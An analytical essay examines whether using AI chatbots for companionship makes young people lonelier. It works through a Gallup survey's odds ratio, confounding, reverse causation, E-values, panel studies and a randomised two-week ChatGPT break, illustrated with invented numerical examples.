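The "other circumstances" that Gallup's researchers mention could include family conflict, money problems, illness or a recent move. Weak support from adults is a strong candidate, partly because of the survey's result about trusted adults. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* emphasises what Christina Bethell of Johns Hopkins University calls relational health, meaning strong relationships between children and the adults around them, from parents to neighbours. Children with such relationships are 12 times more likely to flourish, according to the article. Although flourishing is not the same as being free of loneliness, a child without close adults could easily be lonely and fail to flourish.

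A boy might eat alone and feel lonely because his parents work nights and are exhausted when they get home. He also has nobody to ask how to fill in a job application or whether a rash is serious, so he asks ChatGPT, gets used to it and starts telling it about his day. He would have done this even if he weren't lonely. His home life caused both the loneliness and the AI companionship, and neither caused the other, so taking away the chatbot would not make him less lonely.

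If his parents' absence had made him lonely and he had turned to ChatGPT for that reason, loneliness would have caused the AI use, and his home life would have been an earlier cause. Shared circumstances are a separate explanation only when they affect AI use in some way other than through loneliness. Some arguments for this explanation don't distinguish between the two possibilities. De Freitas notes, for example, that people are more likely to become attached to objects and celebrities when those close to them fail to provide security. Such people may be looking for relief from loneliness, or they may just want something dependable.

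De Freitas also raises the possibility of shared circumstances in his own work on people who grieve when a company changes their chatbot. In Boles (2026), *Chatbot attachment issues*, he says that users with strong reactions may have differed from others to begin with, perhaps because they have "fewer offline friends". He suspects that both these differences and the design of the apps contribute to the grief. The same doubt applies to loneliness.

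A shared cause has to be strong to produce a large gap by itself. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 young people lack adult support, and that half of them use AI for companionship and 40% are lonely. Of the other 700, 25% use AI for companionship and 20% are lonely. If users and non-users within each group are equally lonely, about 29% of all users would be lonely, compared with 24% of non-users.

| | Use AI for companionship | Lonely users | Do not use it | Lonely non-users |
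|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack adult support | 150 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Have adult support | 175 | 35 | 525 | 105 |
| Everyone | 325 | 95 (29%) | 675 | 165 (24%) |

In this example, lacking support doubles the chance of both being lonely and using an AI companion, yet the gap in loneliness between users and non-users is only about five points. Several such circumstances together could produce a larger gap. Since the size of Gallup's gap is unknown, it is impossible to say how strong their effects would need to be to explain it.

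### Which explanations can be true together

If loneliness leads to AI companionship and AI companionship deepens loneliness, the two form a loop. Stanford HAI describes this as a "vicious circle": people with few friends use AI companions intensively, see even less of other people and become lonelier. In a 12-month study reported by The Star, researchers propose the same sequence. The loop could begin with loneliness after a breakup or with curiosity about a new app.

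Such a loop does not have to get worse forever. Suppose a breakup raises someone's loneliness by four points, and each extra point leads to enough AI use to add another half point. The first four points add two more, those two add one, and so on, until the total increase levels off at eight points. In this example, AI use doubles the increase in loneliness that the breakup caused.

Relief can also form a loop. A teenager who feels calmer after talking to an AI may find it easier to accept an invitation and make a friend, and may then need the AI less. Shared circumstances can start either loop by making a young person lonely.

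AI companionship can both relieve and deepen loneliness, as long as the two effects don't occur in the same person over the same period. Zhang assumes some short-term relief in the snack comparison, and De Freitas and colleagues make their claim about days and a week, not years, so both could be right about the same user.

The effect may also differ from person to person. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. A hopeful user might grow more confident and a despairing one more withdrawn. This sample is a poor guide to the average teenager, but the idea shows how an average can hide opposite effects. If AI made half of its users three points lonelier and the other half three points less lonely, the average effect would be zero.

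### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it were the only one. All four are consistent with a survey finding that users are lonelier, so the useful differences are in the other two columns.

People often look for comfort when they are loneliest, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. A study that follows new users therefore needs to compare them with people who were just as lonely but didn't start using an AI companion. An experiment's result also depends on what the comparison group does. If Grant and Li are right about mattering, a chatbot should help less than a person does, but that would not prove that it makes anyone lonelier. To test for harm, researchers have to compare AI companionship with what young people would otherwise have done, as the experiments in the table do.

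| Explanation | One-time survey | Study that follows people | Experiment that changes AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness leads to AI companionship | Users are lonelier, because lonely people are more likely to start | Loneliness comes first and predicts later use; starting does not change loneliness | No change in loneliness |
| AI companionship makes people lonelier | Users are lonelier, because use has made them so | New users become lonelier than similar people who don't start | More use increases loneliness; less use reduces it |
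| AI companionship relieves loneliness | Users are lonelier only if lonelier people are the ones who start and relief does not close the gap | New users are lonelier beforehand, then improve more than equally lonely people who don't start | More use reduces loneliness; less use increases it |
| Shared circumstances produce both | Users are lonelier overall, but not when compared with non-users in the same circumstances | Changes in circumstances come before changes in both; neither predicts the other among people in the same circumstances | No change in loneliness, though better circumstances would reduce both |

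## What one survey can show about cause

As Gault reports, Gallup's researchers wrote that their findings "cannot determine" whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or other circumstances explain the link.

*Amigos reais ou virtuais?* (Neto, 2026), an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reports that young people who used AI for companionship had about 70% higher odds of high loneliness than non-users, after adjustment for other factors (an odds ratio of about 1.7). The other coverage does not include this figure. Neto does not list the factors or give the loneliness rate in either group. If 25% of non-users were highly lonely, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 36% of users were.

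For comparison, Neto reports that high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of in-person friendships rose, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Loneliness is therefore linked about as strongly to AI companionship as to having poor rather than good in-person friendships, although the friendship figures may not be adjusted.

### Why asking once leaves the order unknown

In an invented group of 900 young people, 300 use AI for companionship, and 90 of them (30%) are lonely. Of the 600 who don't, 120 (20%) are lonely. The odds ratio is about 1.7, as in Gallup's survey. At least three different histories could lead to these numbers.

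In the first, 210 of the 900 were already lonely before anyone tried AI companions. Lonely people were more likely to start: 90 of the 210 did (43%), compared with 210 of the other 690 (30%). Talking to AI changed nobody's loneliness. This is reverse causation, because loneliness was a reason for using AI but looks like a result of it.

In the second history, 300 people started using AI companions out of curiosity and were no lonelier than anyone else, so 60 of them (20%) were lonely. The companions then made another 30 lonely. In the third, 120 of the 300 (40%) were lonely when they started, and the companions relieved the loneliness of 30 of them.

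A researcher who surveys all 900 people today will get the same answers in each case. A survey taken before anyone started using AI companions would have shown which history was true, because the loneliness rate among future users would have been 30%, 20% or 40%, depending on the history.

The odds ratio cannot show whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to AI use, because it is the same in both directions. Among the lonely people in this example, 90 use AI for companionship and 120 do not, so their odds of using it are 0.75. Among everyone else, the odds are 210 to 480, or 0.44. Dividing 0.75 by 0.44 gives 1.7 again. "AI users have 70% higher odds of being lonely" and "lonely people have 70% higher odds of using AI" describe the same data but suggest different causes.

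The wording of the AI question does not settle whether loneliness or AI use came first. Neto describes young people who have ever used AI as company or as a friend, which puts the AI use in the past, whereas loneliness questions usually concern the present or recent past. But loneliness can last for years. A boy who is lonely in July 2026 may have been lonely since he changed schools in 2023, a year before he first opened Character.AI. Asking him when each began would help only a little, since people are often bad at remembering when a feeling started.

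The survey's results on friendship have the same problem, but the coverage of them was less careful. Neto and Vek both promise in their headlines to reveal which friendships make young people happier, and Gault writes that stronger friendships "made people happier". Happier people may instead find it easier to keep close friends. Vek warns that the survey cannot prove that social media or short videos cause psychological problems, but makes a causal claim about friendship in its headline based on the same kind of evidence.

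The researchers were not entirely consistent either. According to Neto, they concluded that digital friendships seem to add to in-person ones rather than replace them, because only 4% of young people had digital friendships without an in-person friend. But a girl who used to see five friends, and now sees one and talks to four people online, would still have both kinds. The researchers would have needed to know how many in-person friends she had before to tell whether online friends had replaced any of them. They were right to leave the equivalent question about AI open and could have done the same here.

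### How a shared circumstance can produce the whole link

The same 900 people could also have a fourth history, in which neither loneliness nor AI companionship affects the other. In this hypothetical history, 40% of young people without adult support are lonely, compared with 10% of those who have it, whether or not they use AI. Two-thirds of users lack adult support, compared with one-third of non-users.

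| | Users | Lonely users | Non-users | Lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack adult support | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Have adult support | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 300 | 90 (30%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |

The bottom row contains the original 30% and 20%. In each row above it, users and non-users are equally lonely. Users are lonelier overall only because more of them lack adult support. Adult support is a confounder here because it affects both AI companion use and loneliness.

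Adjustment removes this kind of difference by comparing people who are alike. One way is to calculate how lonely each group would be if both had the same mix of people. In the example, 400 of the 900 lack adult support. If users had that mix, 400 in every 900 would have a loneliness rate of 40% and 500 a rate of 10%, for an average of 23%. The calculation for non-users is identical, so the adjusted odds ratio is 1.0. Logistic regression does much the same for many characteristics at once.

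Gallup's figure of 1.7 is already adjusted for other factors. Those factors, as measured, did not explain the whole link, but a confounder that the researchers left out or measured badly could still contribute to it.

Adjusting for the right thing can still mislead if it is measured badly. Suppose one in five of the 900 people gives the wrong answer about adult support, regardless of AI use or loneliness. Among those who say they lack support, 37% of users and 30% of non-users would then be lonely. Among those who say they have it, the figures would be 20% and 13%. The gap is nearly seven points in both groups, even though AI companionship has no effect in this example. It remains because users and non-users who give the same answer still differ in how much support they have. Among those who say they have support, a third of users lack it, compared with a ninth of non-users.

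Adult support is hard to measure with a few survey questions. A 17-year-old and his sister may disagree about whether an uncle they see twice a year counts as a trusted adult.

### Why adjusting for friendship could hide a real effect

Adding more characteristics to the equation does not always make the result more accurate. Friendship quality is the clearest example, because AI companionship might change it.

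Suppose 300 of the 900 people were chosen at random to use AI for companionship. At first, a third of users and a third of non-users have weak friendships. AI companionship then weakens the friendships of another 100 users, perhaps because they stop calling people in the evening. Now 200 of the 300 users have weak friendships, compared with 200 of the 600 non-users. If 40% of people with weak friendships are lonely and 10% of the others are, every number is the same as in the table above, and only the row labels change, from adult support to friendship quality.

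Suppose instead that AI companionship caused the entire gap, raising the loneliness rate among users from 20% to 30% by weakening their friendships. A researcher who adjusts for friendship quality will compare users and non-users whose friendships are equally weak, find no difference, and may conclude that AI companionship is harmless. The adjustment has removed the effect she was trying to measure, an error statisticians call over-adjustment.

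Leaving friendship quality out of the analysis can also be a mistake. Some young people had weak friendships first, and these may have led both to loneliness and to talking to a chatbot. In that case friendship quality is a confounder, and the researcher should adjust for it. For others in the same survey, chatbot use may have come first and weakened their friendships. The calculation is the same in both cases, so choosing the right analysis requires knowing which came first, and a single survey does not show that.

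A sensible compromise is to publish the odds ratio both with and without adjustment for friendship quality. If the adjustment lowered the ratio from 1.7 to, say, 1.2, researchers would know that friendship was closely involved, but not whether it was a cause or a consequence of using AI. It is unclear whether Gallup's 1.7 was already adjusted for friendship quality.

Judging by the survey's figures, friendship quality would not explain much of the link between AI companion use and loneliness. High loneliness was 11 points more common among young people with the lowest-quality in-person friendships than among those with the highest. If that difference is a fair guide to how much friendship quality matters, moving one user in ten from the best friendships to the worst would raise loneliness among users by only about one point. Friendship quality could produce the whole 11-point gap between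 non-users (25%) and users (36%) only if nearly all users had poor friendships and nearly all non-users had good ones. The quality of online-only friendships would explain even less, because high loneliness was 32% or 33% whatever their quality.

These ratings are crude, however. A girl might rate her best friend as highly as ever but feel less satisfied with the friendship because a chatbot answers faster, which could make her lonelier.

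### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for something they did not measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a link away. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding published a simple measure for this in 2017, called the E-value. It starts from the ratio of rates (RR), which is the loneliness rate among users divided by the rate among non-users:

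E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the invented example, users are 1.5 times as likely to be lonely as non-users. The E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. A hidden circumstance could explain the whole link if it were at least 2.4 times as common among users as among non-users and made people at least 2.4 times as likely to be lonely.

A circumstance can be weaker on one side if it is stronger on the other. In the example, lack of adult support was only twice as common among users, but it made loneliness four times as likely. If the two strengths are *a* and *b*, the largest ratio of rates they can produce is:

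(a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Strengths of 2 and 4 give 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6, which is enough to explain a ratio of 1.5, but strengths of 2 and 2 give only 1.33, which is too small.

Gallup's figure of 1.7 is an odds ratio, and because high loneliness is common, it has to be converted to a ratio of rates before calculating the E-value. Using 1.7 unconverted would give an E-value of 2.8, which is too high. The conversion depends on the share of non-users who are highly lonely. The rate of high loneliness runs from 21% to 33% among the friendship groups for which Neto gives figures, so 20%, 25% and 30% are reasonable values to try.

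| Highly lonely non-users (assumed) | Highly lonely users | Ratio of rates | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| 25% | 36% | 1.45 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 42% | 1.40 | 2.16 |

The E-value is therefore a little over 2 under each assumption. The 1.7 is already adjusted, so the hidden circumstance would need this strength beyond everything the researchers took into account.

A single hidden cause would need to be linked to loneliness about as strongly as very high digital attachment is, and to be more than twice as common among AI users. Depression might meet both conditions, but living in a city or having a part-time job probably would not.

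Several weaker circumstances could together explain the link. In an earlier example, a circumstance that doubled the chance of both loneliness and AI companionship produced a ratio of about 1.2. Two such circumstances that were unrelated to each other, and whose effects multiplied, would produce a ratio of about 1.4, which would explain nearly all of Gallup's link. Young people's problems also tend to occur together. The same respondent might have money worries, a recent move and few adults to talk to.

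The E-value also does not test for reverse causation, so even a very high one would not count against it. If young people turn to AI because they are lonely, that could explain the link without any hidden circumstance.

### The evidence on trusted adults

The survey contains evidence that young people's circumstances are linked to their social lives. Fewer than one in 20 young people had none of the three kinds of close friend, according to Neto. Several characteristics were more common in this group, but the researchers wrote that "one stands out in particular: not having a trusted adult outside the family" (quoted in Gault).

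The link between trusted adults and friendship remained substantial after adjustment for other factors, including the quality of the relationship with parents or caregivers. Without that adjustment, a lack of trusted adults might only have reflected trouble at home. The result suggests either that teachers, coaches, neighbours and other adults matter to friendship apart from that relationship, or that some other factor explains the link.

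This result makes adult support a plausible confounder, but it concerns having friends, not using AI or feeling lonely. It does not show that young people without a trusted adult use AI for companionship more often. Here too, it is unclear whether the friends or the adult support came first. A coach might introduce a boy to friends, or a boy might join his friends' football team and meet the coach there. Moving to a new city could also separate a child from both friends and trusted adults.

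Young people with no close friends are also too few to explain much of the loneliness among AI users. Suppose they make up 5% of all young people, half of them use AI for companionship, and 60% are highly lonely, compared with 27% of everyone else. They would add only about one percentage point to the gap in loneliness between users and non-users. Lacking a trusted adult may be much more common, including among young people who have friends, so it could explain more of the gap.

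The researchers could test this with the answers they already have. They would need to report how many young people with and without a trusted adult used AI for companionship, and compare the loneliness of users and non-users within each group. Adult support would become a leading explanation if the gap in loneliness almost disappeared, as in the invented table, and a much less convincing one if the gap stayed the same.

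Slashdot quotes the researchers' overall conclusion that relationship quality and "the wider social context" matter greatly for young people. This is probably true, but other research supports it better than a single survey can.

### Self-reports and "ever used"

This analysis relies entirely on what respondents said about themselves. Random mistakes in answers about AI or loneliness usually make a link look weaker, but mistakes that affect both answers can create one. Someone too embarrassed to admit to loneliness may also hide that they confide in a chatbot, while a more open person with the same life admits to both. The link found in the survey would then partly reflect how open respondents were.

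A few careless respondents can create a false link between AI companionship and loneliness. Suppose that among 950 attentive respondents, 30% have used AI for companionship and 20% are lonely, with no link between the two. If another 50 people click "yes" to everything to finish quickly and get paid, the loneliness rate rises to 32% among apparent users and stays at 20% among non-users. Those 50 people are only 5% of the sample, but they produce an odds ratio of 1.9, which is larger than Gallup's.

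Survey companies try to catch careless respondents with attention checks, such as a question that tells them which answer to choose. In the introduction to a different survey, *Pulse AI Chatbots Survey Questions May 2026* (2026), the Digital Wellness Lab warns that anyone who fails these checks will not be paid and that it will tell their survey company. The Lab also promises confidentiality and says that there are no right or wrong answers, which should make people more willing to be honest. If Gallup used similar checks, careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole link, but attention checks do not catch people who read the questions carefully and answer dishonestly.

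Asking only whether someone has ever used AI for companionship also groups light users with heavy ones, so researchers cannot check whether loneliness rises with the amount of use. Such a rise would be consistent with AI companionship causing loneliness but would not prove it, because loneliness may also lead people to use AI more.

Gallup's question counts former users as well as current ones, so it includes a girl who talked to Replika after moving to a new town, made friends there and then deleted the app. A survey of current users would miss her, and if many people stop once they feel better, users would look lonelier in that survey than in Gallup's. Gallup's question avoids that bias, but researchers can't tell from the answers whether she stopped because the app had helped, because it had not, or because she no longer needed it.

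### What the survey does establish

Among the young people surveyed, those who had used AI for companionship were more likely to report high loneliness, even after the researchers adjusted for the factors they chose. Chance is very unlikely to explain this. If the sample were random and about a third of the 15,925 respondents were users, the 95% confidence interval for an odds ratio of 1.7 would run from roughly 1.6 to 1.8. The real uncertainty is larger because most of the samples were not random, but the interval would have to be much wider to include 1.0.

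AI companionship is also common. Neto confirms that the 33% is a median across countries, so about a third of respondents in a typical surveyed country had used AI this way. The result gives little information about people younger than 15 or older than 22. Only Kenya and South Africa had probability samples.

Most young people who use AI for companionship are probably not highly lonely. If 36% of users and 25% of non-users are highly lonely, nearly two-thirds of users are not. Most highly lonely young people would also be non-users. A third of young people use AI for companionship, so about 12 in every 100 young people would be highly lonely users and about 17 would be highly lonely non-users. A parent or doctor who looked for loneliness only among users would miss more than half of the young people who are highly lonely.

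## Studies that follow people over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or AI companionship tends to change first. Few studies have done this, and almost none have followed teenagers. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, call such evidence on adolescents "especially limited".

### The cross-lagged panel design

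In a cross-lagged panel design, researchers measure both loneliness and AI use at least twice and check whether each predicts later change in the other. With two surveys, they fit two equations:

later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier AI use

later AI use = d + e × earlier AI use + f × earlier loneliness

Suppose the surveys take place in January and May. A positive c means that among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used AI more were lonelier in May. A positive f means that among people who used AI equally in January, the lonelier ones used it more in May. If both are positive, loneliness and AI use may each increase the other.

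Researchers usually report c and f in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. If c is 0.1, someone whose AI use is one standard deviation above average will later be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than her earlier loneliness would predict.

The time between surveys also matters. *Cross-lagged analysis of the effect of adolescent loneliness on collective responsibility* used surveys a year apart, which makes sense for a study of teenagers' values. If talking to a chatbot made someone lonelier for only a week, surveys that far apart would almost certainly miss it.

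### Separating lasting differences from change

Suppose a shy boy is lonely all year and talks to a Character.AI character most evenings. He takes the January survey after a good week, so he reports little loneliness. In May he reports his usual loneliness. In the data he appears as a heavy AI user who became lonelier, although nothing in his life has changed.

Enough people like him can produce a link in both directions. Suppose lasting differences between people account for half of the variation in their answers about loneliness and AI use, and passing ups and downs with no further effect account for the other half. If the lasting differences in loneliness and in AI use correlate at 0.6, c and f will both be about 0.16, even though neither loneliness nor AI use affects the other.

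To avoid this, researchers can estimate each person's usual level and study departures from it, asking, for example, whether a girl who is lonelier than usual in January uses AI more than usual in May. This method, the random-intercept model, needs at least three surveys. *Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety in adolescence* used four, and it criticises most earlier long-term studies of its subject for mixing lasting differences between people with changes within each person.

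Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as where they grew up, but not of things that change. If a girl's parents separate in April, she might start confiding in ChatGPT right away but become lonely only over the summer, as she loses touch with friends from her old neighbourhood. Surveys in May and September would show AI use rising first and loneliness second, even though the separation caused both.

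Depression and anxiety are the obvious candidates for a confounder that changes over time. *Reciprocal effects between loneliness and sleep disturbances from adolescence to mid-adulthood* used Norwegian health surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2017. Most of the links over time between loneliness and poor sleep were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for anxiety and depression. Researchers can rule out such influences more convincingly by randomly assigning who uses AI, as Zhao and colleagues did.

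### Evidence that loneliness comes first

The earliest relevant study of adolescents predates widespread chatbot use. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?*, surveyed Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. Those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The researchers concluded that "excessive panic about AI dependence is currently unnecessary".

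OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so the AI these adolescents knew was probably mostly voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaomi's Xiaoai. The researchers measured anxiety and depression, not loneliness. Their finding about motives is more relevant to AI companionship. The desire to escape from problems and the desire for social contact both helped to explain why distressed adolescents became dependent, while the desire for entertainment or practical help did not.

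AI dependence differs from AI companionship. Huang and colleagues define dependence as excessive use with addictive tendencies and possible harm, while *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* defines it as over-reliance on AI for mental tasks. By the second definition, a student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT is dependent, even if he has never talked to it for company. A girl who chats with a Replika character every Sunday uses AI for companionship but may not depend on it.

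Later research on dependence has not settled the question. In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, a study with three surveys, more dependent students were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and had slightly less anxiety as a result. The researchers warn that this does not make dependence protective. They asked about things such as insecurity without AI and pressure to keep up with others, so high scores may partly identify students who are busy with coursework.

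The most direct test of both directions is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026). They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year, asking about their social use of chatbots, their emotional isolation and, more broadly, their social connection. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, as did people who felt less connected.

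In Gallup's survey, social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could therefore count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups are an unlikely confounder in this study. This result is also weak evidence against the view that loneliness leads people to AI, which would predict more chatbot use after a breakup. Perhaps too few participants had a breakup during the year for the researchers to detect a small increase.

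### Evidence that AI companionship comes first

Folk and Dunn also found some support for the opposite direction. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. But chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in social connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months of talking to a chatbot would hardly change, while feelings of isolation change more easily. This is plausible, but the result could also come from measuring isolation with a single question, since a passing mood could easily have affected the answers. Unless the analysis fully separated lasting loneliness from passing moods, people like the shy boy could have produced some of the link.

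Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who try several analyses without committing to one in advance are more likely to find a link by chance. Hedrih and the Association for Psychological Science do not give the size of the link in either direction. The Association reports only that even small increases in chatbot use made a difference.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who already used Character.AI twice, about a year apart. The researchers measured how intensively participants used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. To measure wellbeing, the researchers averaged answers to six questions, only one of which was about loneliness.

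None of the three measures of chatbot use in the first survey directly predicted wellbeing in the second. The coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found an indirect link, however. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower wellbeing. This link was also tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03.

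The indirect link does not establish which came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and later wellbeing in the same survey. They also measured time with people only in that second survey, so the same problem affects the finding that heavy users had lower wellbeing because they spent less time with people. A man whose closest friends had moved away that year would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps chat more with Character.AI, even though the chatbot was not why he saw fewer people.

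The researchers' own check gives another reason for doubt. They estimated how much people might have used chatbots at points between the two surveys and repeated the analysis with those estimates. The link between chatbot use and later wellbeing stayed negative, but it was weaker for estimates closer to the first survey. If earlier chatbot use strongly affected later wellbeing, it should have remained a good predictor. The researchers did not test whether low wellbeing led to heavier chatbot use.

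Zhang and colleagues show one way that AI companionship can begin without loneliness. People who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey used them more for companionship a year later (a coefficient of 0.32), even among people with the same initial companionship use. For example, someone who starts with role-playing games for fun may gradually begin to treat a character as company.

Only 37% of the original participants took the second survey, mainly because many had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. People with higher wellbeing and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but they could not know how the missing people felt a year later. If many of them were heavy users who were doing well, the study would make AI companionship look worse than it is.

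### A study of students with the opposite result

The study with participants closest in age to Gallup's found that support from AI predicted less loneliness. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed Chinese students aged 17 to 24 three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. Hu measured loneliness with an eight-question version of the UCLA scale, scored from 8 to 32.

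Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, with a coefficient of −0.17. A student one standard deviation above average in perceived support scored about 0.9 points lower on the loneliness scale. Between the first and second surveys, the coefficient was only −0.04 and not statistically significant. Feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness only among students with good support from other people, not among those with little.

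Hu also found a way that AI support might increase loneliness. Students who felt more supported by AI were more anxious about social situations eight weeks later (coefficients of about 0.16 in both intervals), and more anxious students later became lonelier. AI may have made it easy for them to avoid practising with people. Equally, students who were becoming anxious may have valued AI more because it could not judge them.

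These results concern how supportive students found AI, not whether they used it for companionship. Two students could use a chatbot for the same amount of time and feel very differently about it, and some of the questions were about information and practical help. Hu tried to use a random-intercept model to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but the calculation did not produce a stable answer. Lasting differences alone could therefore produce coefficients like these.

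The depression figures in the study are also hard to reconcile. Average scores were almost identical in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, but the share of students with at least moderate symptoms rose from 55% to 73%. The discrepancy matters because Hu used depression scores to adjust the main result. Before adjustment for depression and support from other people, that result was only −0.09, compared with −0.17 afterward.

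### Which direction has more support

The table uses "distress" for loneliness, anxiety, depression or low wellbeing, depending on what the researchers measured.

| Study | People at the start | Average age | Length | Missed a later survey | Distress predicted later AI use or dependence | AI use, dependence or support predicted later distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5,057 adolescents in China | 13 | Spring to autumn 2022 | 24% | Yes | No |
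| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults in four countries | 40 | 12 months | 54% missed at least one | Yes, on both measures | Yes, on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users in the US | 30 | 12 months | 63% | Not tested | No direct link |
| Hu | 1,500 students in China | 19 | About 16 weeks | 20% | Not reported | Less loneliness in one of two intervals, more social anxiety in both |

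There is somewhat more evidence that loneliness leads people to AI. Folk and Dunn found this on both of their measures, and Huang and colleagues found something similar for anxiety and depression. Nagata and colleagues also conclude that distress comes before AI use more consistently than after it, but they rely on the same 2022 study of Chinese adolescents, so their conclusion is not separate evidence. The evidence that AI companionship deepens loneliness comes mainly from a single question in one exploratory study.

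The known effect sizes for AI on later loneliness or wellbeing are all small. The largest coefficient, Hu's −0.17, suggests relief rather than harm. Its magnitude is close to the 0.16 that lasting differences produced in the invented example. Small effects could still add up over several years, but no study here lasted longer than about one year.

These findings are hard to apply to Gallup's respondents, who are aged 15 to 22 and live in 16 countries. Folk and Dunn's four countries are all in Gallup's survey, but their participants were 40 on average. Many people of that age have a partner, colleagues and friends they have known for 20 years, while a 17-year-old can lose most of her daily company when school ends. A chatbot might then matter more to her, or she might forget about it once she makes friends at university. The two Chinese studies had participants closer in age to Gallup's but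 did not measure companionship.

A study designed for this question would start with 14-year-olds who had never used AI for companionship and survey them every few months. Researchers could then see how lonely the teenagers were before their first conversation with an AI companion, which none of these studies recorded.

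## Experiments that change people's use of AI

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who uses AI. A lonely person is as likely to end up in one group as in the other, and so is someone whose parents have just separated. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike, even in ways that nobody measured. If one group is clearly lonelier a month later, reverse causation and hidden confounders are unlikely explanations.

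The result still depends on what the comparison group did. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and their loneliness declined. But loneliness often eases with time, and without a group of similar people who had no chatbot, nobody can tell how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

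### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

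Loneliness fell further in the 14-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The coefficient β is the difference between the groups' average changes in loneliness, in standard deviations of the starting scores. If the standard deviation was 10 points on the UCLA scale, the longer break lowered loneliness by one point more than the shorter one. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who took the longer break would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, instead of 50. The p-value means that if the longer break made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of experiments.

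The 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice the estimate or close to zero. The odds ratio of 1.7 in Gallup's survey corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, three times the estimated effect of the break.

Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey and the earlier estimate is well within the new estimate's interval of roughly −0.30 to −0.03. The 14-day group also reported using AI less, which might explain why the difference lasted, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use.

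This experiment did not test AI companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and one in five had never used AI socially. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. People who used a companion app such as Replika but not ChatGPT would not have qualified for the study.

The experiment tested whether everyday use of AI displaces human contact, and some results suggest that it does. People in the 14-day group had more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and felt more supported by others (β = 0.10). The gap between groups in how many people they talked to each day widened over the two weeks. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of consulting AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned this, and 42% reported little or no change in social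 life.

If the break helped because AI had been displacing human contact, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most, but the effect did not depend on daily use. People with older accounts did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become more embedded in their routines, but long-standing users may also differ in other ways.

Participants also knew how long their break was, and some may have expected to feel better without AI. The comparison group took a one-day break, which was meant to reduce this problem. Mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly, which counts against the idea that participants simply gave more positive answers to every question.

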